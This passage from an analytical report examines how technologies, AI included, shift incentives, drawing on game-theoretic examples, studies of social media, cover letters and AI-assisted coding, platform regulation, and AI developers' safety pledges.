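The drafting tool makes work easier for every ward, but they still hide beds. Forecasts would change that choice if the penalty were 10, because hiding a bed would then mean a loss of 7. Ercole treats the chance of detection as fixed, but notes that wards may adapt their behaviour to avoid it. Extra staff, by contrast, remove the ward's reason for hiding the bed, so nobody has to monitor the ward.

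Ercole concludes that effort-saving tools do not, in general, change which behaviour is stable. He allows an exception for tools that save much more effort on one option than on the other. The two-firm game is a case this exception doesn't cover. The coding tool saved a firm eight months whether or not it tested, but testing now took up half of the time to a release instead of a sixth, so skipping it gave a firm a bigger lead over a rival that tested. Ercole's model excludes such cases because it lets effort-saving tools change only the effort an option takes, not the benefit it brings.

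Ercole says AI that changes who bears the risk is not yet common in healthcare. Its effect comes mainly from the hospital's promise of extra staff, which managers could make without any AI. A hospital that introduced the AI and the promise together and then saw more beds reported would not know how much the software had contributed.

The argument also has a gap. Ercole shows when a ward does better to report its bed while all the others hold theirs back, and infers that it is then an equilibrium for all wards to report. But if a ward reports because its bed is the only one relieving the emergency department, that reason disappears once every other ward reports too. The inference holds if reporting has become less burdensome for the ward than holding back, as in the table, but may not hold otherwise. The paper contains no hospital data on how burdensome each choice is.

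### A rival's sensors

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, a state's incentives change because of a technology that only its rival has. Suppose country A keeps missiles on submarines that country B cannot find. B then acquires AI that picks out submarines in sonar recordings. A's weapons have not changed, but A can no longer count on hiding them.

In a crisis, A's leaders think there is a probability q that B is about to attack. If A strikes first, B's retaliation costs it 60. If A waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. If A waits and B attacks, A loses 70 while its submarines are safe, and 100 once B can destroy them and dictate terms. Striking first costs A less when

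60 < q × (loss if attacked)

While A's submarines are safe, A does better to strike only if q is above 60/70, or 86%. Once B can find them, the threshold falls to 60%. If A's leaders put the chance of an attack at 70%, they would have waited before but would now do better to strike. B's leaders can work this out too. That gives them more reason to fear an attack and perhaps to launch one, which raises q.

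The sensors let B find A's submarines, so A can no longer hide them. In this report's terms, B's new affordance removes one of A's, which changes A's incentives. A researcher who studied only the people using the sensors would describe B's navy and miss the effect on A.

The example holds only if A knows about the sensors and would lose less by striking first than by being attacked. If B keeps the sensors secret, A's leaders will calculate as before, and if B boasts about sensors that don't work, they will recalculate anyway. If B's own missiles were so well hidden that A would lose 100 to retaliation, A's leaders would never gain by striking first, however good B's sensors were. A can also respond in other ways, such as building quieter submarines or negotiating. The numbers are guesses about a war that nobody has fought, so the calculation shows only that it is coherent to reason from a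 rival's sensors to a state's incentives.

### Competition that removes those who refuse

In all these models, actors recognise which option benefits them most and choose it. Allan Dafoe proposed a different process in 2015. He argued that economic and military competition limit which ways of living can last, whatever the people involved prefer. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he restated the idea as a reply to the saying that technology merely opens a door: "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." Groups can ignore a new technology until one of them gains an advantage from it. The others must then adopt it or lose resources to that group.

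The two-firm game can include this process. Suppose a firm needs to earn 5 a year to repay its loans. If its manager insists on testing while the rival skips it, the firm earns 4 and eventually closes, so testing disappears from the market even though she never changed her mind.

Selection of this kind can be slow. Suppose 10 of 100 equal firms use AI and grow 10% a year faster than the other 90, and no other firm adopts it. After ten years the AI users have 22% of the market, and they pass half after about 23 years. If a whole trade adopted AI within three years and few firms closed, most managers must have changed their minds.

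Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without the technology for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After some 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

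Dafoe chose this case because the pressure is easy to see, and he says few others are as clear. It also shows how long a group can resist that pressure when its competitors are far away. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan is an island and would have had much less freedom on the Asian steppe. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined considerably in the modern era, so selection pressure is probably stronger today on a software firm than on a government.

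More often, people anticipate the pressure. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building one aeroplane after another and seeing which crash. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. Because those leaders respond to a threat before it removes anyone, it is hard to separate selection from ordinary choice in the historical record.

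Dafoe also suggests why constructivists and determinists have long disagreed. Researchers who study individual decisions up close tend to conclude that people shape technology, while those who study centuries tend to conclude that technology shapes people. He compares the first group to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who reject a colleague's finding that the tide follows the moon because she can't say how the moon moves water. He proposes competition as the mechanism by which technology could shape people over the long run. That would help explain why interviews rarely reveal the mechanism, since wars and bankruptcies are uncommon in any one office or year.

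### One outcome, several models

Suppose every insurer in a country has stopped checking claims by hand. All the models in this section could produce this result, and so could a cause that has nothing to do with rivals. Granovetter borrowed Max Weber's example of people on a street who put up their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. He warned that inferring what individuals want from what a group does is hazardous.

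| Explanation | When firms adopt | What happens to a firm that holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting pays whatever rivals do | As soon as the tool is good enough | It earns less than it could have |
| Thresholds | After enough other firms have adopted | The pressure on it grows with each new adopter |
| Selection | Few firms change their practice | It shrinks or closes |
| A common cause, such as a shortage of claims staff | At about the same time | Its rivals' adoption makes no difference to it |

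These patterns can overlap. Firms with low thresholds may move almost together, and a firm may adopt early because it expects selection later. Even so, knowing the order in which firms adopted and what happened to those that didn't would rule out some explanations.

A model's inputs have to come from outside it. It follows from arithmetic that firms stop testing when s exceeds 4, but somebody has to find out whether s is 3 or 6 in a particular market, and the firms themselves may not know until one of them has skipped its tests. A fine for skipping tests, or an agreement between firms to test, would add another number that a regulator would have to estimate. Researchers can estimate some of these quantities from past behaviour, but AI keeps changing them, so a value of s from last year's coding tools may already be too low.

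## Data on whole markets and populations

Researchers can sometimes use data from a real market to measure the payoffs that a formal model has to assume. They compare whole colleges or companies, or follow one market over time, so their results include the spillovers that a trial of individuals leaves out.

A change in a total may be only the sum of many individual changes. Suppose 100 illustrators get an AI tool and each draws 20% more pictures. Their total output rises by 20%, even if nobody's incentives have changed. If magazines then cut their fee per picture by a third, an illustrator who has never used the tool earns less for the same work, which gives her a new reason to adopt it. To detect this change in incentives, researchers have to measure what people gain from an action when their own use of the technology hasn't changed.

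### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it reached American colleges at different dates (Medical Xpress, 2022). In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this staggered rollout to compare students' mental health at colleges with Facebook and colleges that did not yet have it.

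Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the share of students reporting depression rises from 25% to 28% at colleges that get Facebook, and from 20% to 21% over the same period at colleges that don't have it yet. The method attributes the extra 2 points to Facebook, regardless of the groups' different starting levels.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health and made them more likely to say that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* reports effects of 7% for depression and 20% for anxiety. The researchers compared colleges, so their estimates also cover students who never joined and may have suffered from being left out, although the newspaper describes the figures as effects on students with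 an account. The study's evidence suggests that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

The main rival explanation is that the first colleges to get Facebook, which included Harvard, Columbia, Stanford and Yale, were unusual. If pressure on students was already growing faster there than elsewhere, a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly attribute the effects of that pressure to Facebook. The staggered dates make this less likely, because another cause would have had to reach each college at about the same time as Facebook.

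This is good evidence of an effect on whole communities, which the feed experiments could not provide because they involved only a few users scattered across a platform. The researchers measured how students felt, not what a student would lose by staying off the site, so it is not evidence about incentives.

### The cost of leaving alone

Economists usually value a product by how much its users would pay for it, or how much they would have to be paid to give it up, assuming everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this method is misleading when a product's popularity harms people who don't use it, as when people who are inactive on social media miss out socially.

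Suppose Maya would want $40 to give up Instagram for a month while her friends stay on it, but would pay $10 for everyone, including her, to leave. By the usual method, Instagram is worth $40 to her. But compared with a world without Instagram, she is $10 worse off as a user and would be $50 worse off as the only one of her friends to quit, so she stays.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments about TikTok and Instagram with college students, whose answers had real financial consequences. The platforms' value was positive by the usual measure but negative once the harm to non-users was included. Large shares of active users preferred each platform not to exist.

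Some students may have been expressing disapproval of the companies. It is also easier to say what one would miss by quitting alone than to imagine a college where nobody has the app. Students live unusually close to their friends, so other adults may feel less pressure to join.

Unlike the Facebook study, this one shows the kind of incentive that structural accounts describe, because a student's gain from staying depends on others staying. The accountants with work phones faced the same form of pressure. But the experiments measured the pressure at one moment and did not track how it built up.

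### What a good letter is worth

Generative AI can also remove an incentive. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a demanding action can reveal someone's ability if it is easier for able people. Suppose an interview is worth 5 to any applicant, and the effort of writing a letter tailored to the job is equivalent to losing 2 for a strong applicant and 6 for a weak one, who takes much longer to write it. If a good letter earns an interview, a strong applicant gains 3 by writing one and a weak applicant loses 1, so only strong applicants write good letters and employers can rely on the letters.

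AI then cuts the costs to 0.2 and 0.6. A strong applicant would now gain 4.8 and a weak one 4.4, so both send good letters. The letter still costs the weak applicant three times as much, but this no longer deters her. Letters distinguish strong applicants from weak ones only when the value of an interview lies between the two costs.

Suppose 10 strong and 40 weak applicants compete for 10 interviews:

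| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good letters sent | 10 | 50 |
| Chance of an interview with a good letter | 100% | 20% |
| Strong applicants interviewed, on average | 10 | 2 |
| Strong applicant's expected gain | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Weak applicant's expected gain | 0, because she doesn't write | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

With AI, the strong applicant's letter takes a tenth of the effort it used to, but she is still worse off than before. If she writes it herself, she spends effort worth 2 on a chance worth 1. She now has a reason to use AI because others do, at least while employers discard applications without a good letter.

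In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where people hire freelancers for short online jobs. Each applicant sends a brief letter and a bid, the price she would accept. Galdin and Silbert collected data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one fitted the job description. Letters that an applicant had copied almost word for word from an earlier application got no credit for tailoring.

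| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in the bid that would help an applicant as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among those hired | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

"A better letter" here means one that scores a standard deviation higher. Scores varied more than before, so the letters did not all become alike, but employers apparently stopped relying on the differences. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a letter wrote higher-scoring ones and were more likely to do the job well. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

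Galdin and Silbert compared the same market before and after ChatGPT, because no similar market without AI was available. The main rival explanation is therefore that something else changed. Employers may have begun using AI for simple jobs and posting different ones. The average number of applications per job also more than doubled, which may have led employers to read less carefully. The timing supports the explanation based on letters. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored three points higher raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30–40%. This advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fell to about 10% after the website introduced its AI tool the following April.

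Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by modeling the market before ChatGPT and removing the letters. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay to accept a job, so they struggled to compete on price. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for hiring less able people. Nobody has observed these shifts in actual hiring. Real letters kept some of their value, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect so far.

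Good application letters became less valuable to applicants, which is the clearest evidence here that generative AI has changed an incentive. The change affected all applicants, including those who still wrote their own letters. It doesn't show how individual applicants responded, although the average time between opening a job description and applying fell from about 1.5 minutes to 1.1.

### More papers on fewer topics

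*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) compared natural scientists who used AI in their research with those who did not. The AI users published about three times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. Research as a whole, however, covered a narrower range of topics. Doshi and Hauser found a similar pattern in AI-assisted stories, which were better individually but more alike.

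Another explanation is that ambitious or well-funded scientists adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. They also identified AI use from what scientists wrote in their papers, so they missed people who used it without mentioning it.

Even if AI caused the whole difference in citations, the figure of 4.84 could mislead, because scientists compete for attention. Suppose ten scientists receive 10 citations each, five of them adopt AI, and the total stays at 100. If the users then receive 4.84 times as many citations as the others, they get about 16.6 each and the others get 3.4. The users have gained 66%, and half of the gap comes from what the others lost. If all ten adopted AI, they would be back at 10 each. The total probably grows as scientists publish more, so the truth is likely to lie between this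 case and one in which the others lose nothing.

The range of topics might narrow simply because many scientists separately decide to work where there is plenty of data for AI to analyse. It might also narrow because incentives change, if scientists on neglected topics find it harder to win grants or readers once their colleagues have left. Hao and colleagues show that AI users receive larger rewards, but their comparison can't distinguish these two possibilities.

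### A company that wanted twice as much code

Data from a single company can reveal spillovers between colleagues. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of "pull requests", which are bundles of code changes that developers submit for review before they are added to the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

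The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared 451 developers before and after they adopted it, using 113 people who never adopted it to account for the general trend. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave rises of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

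The main rival explanation is that developers gamed the target, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found little sign of this. Output barely changed when the target was announced and rose only as each person started using AI. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, though longer code isn't necessarily more useful.

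The spillover fell on code reviewers. The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while its reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%, and the share with comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%.

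A trial that gave AI to half of the developers would have missed most of this, because the same reviewers check everyone's code. It might also have exaggerated the benefit of AI, since colleagues without it would have waited longer for reviews.

As in the two-firm game, faster writing made checking the slow step. Human oversight shrank here inside one company under an internal target, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode it. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out defects that take longer to appear.

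He and colleagues recorded what reviewers did but did not measure how careful reviewing benefited or burdened them. A reviewer with twice the load may have approved code without comment because her manager wanted speed, or because she trusted the automated checks. The study therefore shows a spillover but only suggests that incentives changed. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for other firms.

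### More apps, but no more use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces output from lines of code to software that people use. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Because developers who seemed not to use AI might be using it privately, the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. This avoids the problem that few people remain unaffected by AI, but anything else that changed during the year could also affect the results.

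The effects shrank at each stage. The figures combine AI autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

| Output per developer | After adoption, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains, such as reviewing and launching software. Their estimates imply an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code from AI is a poor replacement for that work. A simplified version of their model shows how strong the limit is:

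output = (C⁻³ + H⁻³)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of code, H is human effort on all the work after it, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If C and H both start at 1, output is 0.79. Tripling the code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The main rival explanation for the rise in output is that people adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy period. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer, raised commits by 23%. AI agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 109%, so busy periods probably explain at most a small part of the effect.

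The two coding studies differ on why the gains grow. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose as they gained experience with AI, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains for early users of the coding agent Claude Code jumped when a better model came out, while gains for early users of autocomplete, where the model stayed the same, did not grow in this way. If better models are the cause, a firm that adopts late will miss less than the first company's experience suggests.

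Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores. Since mid-2025, new apps have increased sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google's Play Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores, perhaps because the extra apps are of poor quality or because people need more time to find them. This part of the study compares the stores only with their own past, so it can't isolate the effect of AI.

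Whether the extra apps change other developers' incentives depends on whether those developers lose users. Suppose 100 new apps a month used to share a million uses, or 10,000 each, and now 130 apps share the same million. If the additional 30 attract nobody, the other 100 developers still get 10,000 uses each and have no new reason to change what they do. If the uses spread evenly, each app gets about 7,700, and a developer who works without AI earns 23% less for the same app. The share of new apps without even a modest audience has risen, which fits the idea that many newcomers attract almost nobody. But this isn't conclusive, because some of the apps without an audience might have found users in a less crowded store.

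## Trials and rules that change the design

Market-wide data can show that an incentive has changed, but not what would change it back. For example, Galdin and Silbert found that good application letters lost much of their value, but an obvious remedy, such as a cap on applications per person, would need its own trial. Researchers have tested design changes mostly on social media, where they can alter a feed and watch what users do. Governments have begun to write rules about design, and courts have begun to punish companies for their designs.

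### Prompts and reranked feeds

In June 2020 Twitter began testing a prompt on Android phones. Users who tried to retweet an article they had not opened saw a message saying that headlines don't tell the full story, and had to confirm that they wanted to share it, according to The Next Web's *Twitter will soon call you out for retweeting articles*. Twitter's results, reported in Neowin's *Twitter's experiment to get more people to read articles before tweeting worked* (2020), showed that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Twitter then extended the prompt to everyone.

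Twitter announced these figures in a tweet that gave no starting level. A 40% rise could mean that people went from opening 10 articles in every 100 to opening 14, or from 50 to 70. Some people may also have opened articles without reading them. The test could not show how publishers would respond, and the prompt may even have worsened their incentives by sending more clicks, and so more money, to newspapers with misleading headlines.

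*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that altered people's X feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that passed their feeds through a language model. The model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed in one experiment and added extra ones in the other. Control groups in both experiments saw unaltered feeds.

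| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | 91% lower | 23% higher |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The researchers estimate that each change in warmth equals about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the true gain from moving posts down could plausibly be between 0.2 and 4.1 points. The effects on anger were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly, which suggests that a company could make this change without losing much business.

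Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. A few such posts may cause most of the harm. The added posts also matched each participant's own politics, so they may have had a stronger effect than the ones the extension moved down.

The published version appeared in *Science* in 2025. Co-author Chenyan Jia, quoted by Northeastern University, said the team removed nothing, because of concerns about censorship. The experiment covered only people who used X on a computer and saw a fair amount of politics there. The final survey came a day after the week ended, so it can't show whether the warmth lasted.

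In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer trial, again through a browser extension. It lasted from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X. Participants kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that contradicted stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

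Together, the five feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. They also lowered a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If the index follows a bell curve, the average person with an altered feed was less polarised than about 51% of the control group, compared with 50% if the feeds had no effect. Participants grew warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their support for political violence did not change significantly.

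The changes also did little harm to the platforms. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Adding news was originally meant to improve people's knowledge of the news. It reduced polarisation but did not improve their scores on a test of news knowledge.

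Stray and colleagues suspect that six months was long enough to capture "equilibrium effects", meaning that users had finished adjusting to their new feeds. But as in the Meta experiments, too few people had an altered feed to give politicians and journalists any reason to adjust. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't estimate the effect of changing the feed for everyone on a platform. They expect this would reduce polarisation more, because people who write for attention would start writing more constructively. That is plausible, but a politician's staff might instead learn which phrases the software scores as compassionate and add them to the same attacks.

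### Fixes on a simulated platform

University researchers cannot change Facebook's feed for all its users, but they can change the feed for everyone on a simulated platform. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built one with 500 users. A language model played each user, with a character based on a respondent to an American election survey. The users could post about the news, repost and follow one another.

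The platform soon developed familiar problems. Larooij and Törnberg measured partisan following with the E–I index:

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of follows between groups and I is the number within groups. The index averaged −0.84, so 92% of follows stayed within a group. The most popular tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and users with more extreme views had slightly more followers than others.

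They then tried six remedies, each in a stronger form than a real company would be likely to adopt:

| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Followers spread far more evenly, but extreme users gained influence |
| Fewer widely reposted posts | Followers spread somewhat more evenly |
| More posts from the other party | Little change |
| More posts that show empathy and reasoning | Extreme users lost influence, and follows within a group fell to 87%, but attention became more concentrated |
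| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change, apart from more following and reposting |
| Hidden user biographies | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the trouble comes less from algorithms than from how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through the reposts, and those accounts gain influence. But their starting platform did have a simple algorithm, which filled half of each user's timeline with popular posts by strangers. When the researchers showed the newest posts instead, the inequality in followers shrank considerably. The explanation better fits partisan following, which stayed strong under all six remedies.

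The simulation changed the feed for everyone, so it included one kind of spillover that trials on real platforms miss. But it left out incentives. The simulated users wrote from their biographies and the news, and none had an income or an election that depended on attention. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that they did not model whether people would enjoy using the altered platform, and that language-model users are hard to check against real ones.

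The size of some simulated effects is one reason for caution. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed feeds of real posts to 13,835 simulated users. Placing two news posts near the top of a feed of 40 raised the average number of times a user liked, shared or otherwise responded to news from 0.03 to 1.6 per session. News rose from 1% to 41% of the simulated users' actions.

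Li and colleagues compared another of their designs, which added news without moving it to the top, with an earlier experiment on people and found effects in the same direction. They did not check the sixtyfold result this way. They recommend simulation as a cheap way to choose which designs to test on people, not as a replacement for those tests. Both teams used the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, for their main results, so both sets of results may reflect its quirks. However, Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns on their starting platform with two other models.

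### What the rules require

Legislators, unlike these researchers, can change a design for every user of every competing product. The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or impair their ability to decide freely. It also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use a profile of the user. Few people change a default, so this version may affect few users if they have to find it and switch it on.

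The EU has also used the Act against particular features. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive and breached the Act. TikTok can respond to the finding before any final decision, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

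In the United States, much of the pressure has come from lawsuits. A federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so families, school districts and states have sued over design instead. In 2023 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let claims about weak parental controls and hard-to-delete accounts go forward, but ruled out a claim about endless feeds. In a separate state case in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child.

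When a jury awards damages against a company, the company still decides what to build. It can redesign its product, add warnings, or treat the damages as a cost of business. The cheapest option depends on how many similar cases it expects to lose.

California and China have made rules for companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers systems designed to meet people's social needs. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

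China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. In a draft published in December 2025, the country's internet regulator proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also proposed requiring providers to let users leave easily and to intervene when someone showed signs of dependence.

In Davis's terms, the reminders are only requests, and many heavy users may never see one. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for half an hour five times a day uses it for two and a half hours, but no single session reaches either limit. The Chinese draft's duty to respond to dependence could cover her if the software can detect dependence.

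Both sets of rules are less than a year old, so nobody has yet followed users under them for long. From July 2027, operators in California will have to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but these reports will be of little use for measuring dependence. Researchers with access to an operator's records could run a better test there by comparing users just under 18 with users just over 18, because the law requires the reminders only for minors and the two groups otherwise differ little. This would show whether the reminders shorten conversations, but not whether operators had made the chatbots more engrossing to compensate.

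Rules that name a product can also become outdated. The EU drafted its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had to add generative AI during negotiations (Wellner, 2024). In *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, Wellner proposes classifying risks by the relation between people and a system, using a revised version of Ihde's four relations. One category, "maximum opacity", covers systems that shape how people see the world without revealing how they select what to show, such as news feeds and automatic translation. A rule for this relation would also apply to future products that work this way. But a chatbot can move from one relation to another within a conversation, which could make it hard for companies to know in advance which rules apply to them.

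### Fixing people or fixing systems

Break reminders are also open to an objection that the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein raised in 2022. They distinguished the "i-frame", which treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, from the "s-frame", which looks at the rules and institutions that people act within. They argued that researchers, including themselves, had focused on helping individuals behave better within a bad system, with disappointing results. They also thought this work weakened support for changing the system, and that this suited companies that profit from it. One of their examples is BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

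Some evidence supports this claim of displacement. In experiments that Loewenstein published with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in 2019, people gave less support to a carbon tax when they could also choose to make green electricity the default. This effect disappeared when the researchers played down the cost of the tax and disclosed how little the default would achieve. The effect therefore seems to depend on people overestimating nudges, and accurate information about them could reduce it.

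Commentators on the 2022 article replied that the two approaches can complement each other. British law, for instance, requires employers to enrol their staff in a pension but lets each person opt out, so a rule for the whole system works through a default for each person. The experiments also measured opinions about a proposed policy, and a government that has introduced a mild measure may adopt a stronger one after seeing the first fail.

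Stray and colleagues place their own work on the systemic side, since a platform can change its ranking for everyone. A platform could use the results that way, but the trial itself changed the feeds of scattered individuals. Twitter's prompt is closer to the i-frame, because it asks each reader to be more careful and leaves the ranking alone. Researchers could test whether such measures displace stronger ones by telling half of a group of voters about break reminders for chatbots, then asking everyone whether they support limits on endless scrolling.

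Lagdameo (2023), in *Beyond Instrumentalism*, argues that the most serious dangers of technology are inherent in it and "precisely immune from technological design modifications". Like other critics of Ihde, Lagdameo starts from Heidegger's Enframing, in which people, too, appear as resources, and says that postphenomenologists who study one device at a time end up asking only how to design and use it well.

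Lagdameo applies the same argument to the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who wants the public to take part in designing technology so that it serves democratic values. Lagdameo argues that Feenberg does not consider whether the commitment to democracy is itself a product of technological thinking, which organizes people as citizens who keep institutions running. Lagdameo would keep the word "affordance" but use it for the ways technology disposes people to live and act, including the danger that people themselves become resources.

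A feed reranked to promote compassion still scores people's words and allocates their attention, as the old feed did. Someone who objects to being managed in this way will not be satisfied by feeling warmer towards the other party.

But a danger that no design can change gives no reason to prefer one design over another, and people still have to choose between them. Lagdameo argues from Heidegger's account of what technology is and reports no case in which a redesign failed. Larooij and Törnberg's claim about immunity to redesign is easier to test, because someone could build a platform without reposts and see whether the same problems appeared.

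### Redesign, penalties and rivals

Even a redesign that works can fail if a company loses customers by adopting it. Suppose users of two companion apps spend 60 minutes a day on their app, and each of those minutes is worth £1 million a year to the company. A break reminder would cut a user's time on an app by 6 minutes a day, 4 of which she would spend on the rival app.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
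| Neither has reminders | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Only A has reminders | 54 | 64 |
| Both have reminders | 58 | 58 |

A trial inside app A would correctly find that reminders reduce use of A by 6 minutes. If only A adopts them, it loses £6 million a year, and its users' total time on both apps falls by just 2 minutes. If a law requires reminders on both apps, each company loses £2 million, a third of what A would lose by adopting them alone.

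A penalty has to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the rule. If B keeps its reminders and A drops them, time spent on A rises from 58 to 64 minutes, which is worth £6 million to A. A regulator who catches one offender in four would need a fine of more than £24 million. She could set the fine without knowing anything about reminders, but she would need a good estimate of what a minute is worth to the company.

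The companies have no reason to agree to have reminders, because both earn more when neither has them, so it would take a law. The two software firms that stopped testing for safety did have a reason to agree, since each would have earned more if both had kept testing. Rivals can restrain themselves by agreement only when they would all prefer joint restraint and can check that the others are complying. Competition law may also limit what they can agree to.

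Developers of advanced AI often describe their situation as the second kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe, but it dropped that unilateral pledge in February 2026. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections. In the two-firm game, too, a firm that restrains itself alone loses ground without protecting many people.

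That is the company's explanation, and a business that wanted to keep growing would have reason to give it even if it were false. The episode is still good evidence about pledges. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, which is also when it is hardest to keep, and the company dropped this one before it was tested.

The July 2026 call for coordinated pacing starts from the same problem but asks developers to slow down together. Coordination would remove the disadvantage of going first if each developer could see that the others had slowed down. A company can quickly check whether a rival's released products have a break reminder, but it can't see from outside how large a model the rival is training.
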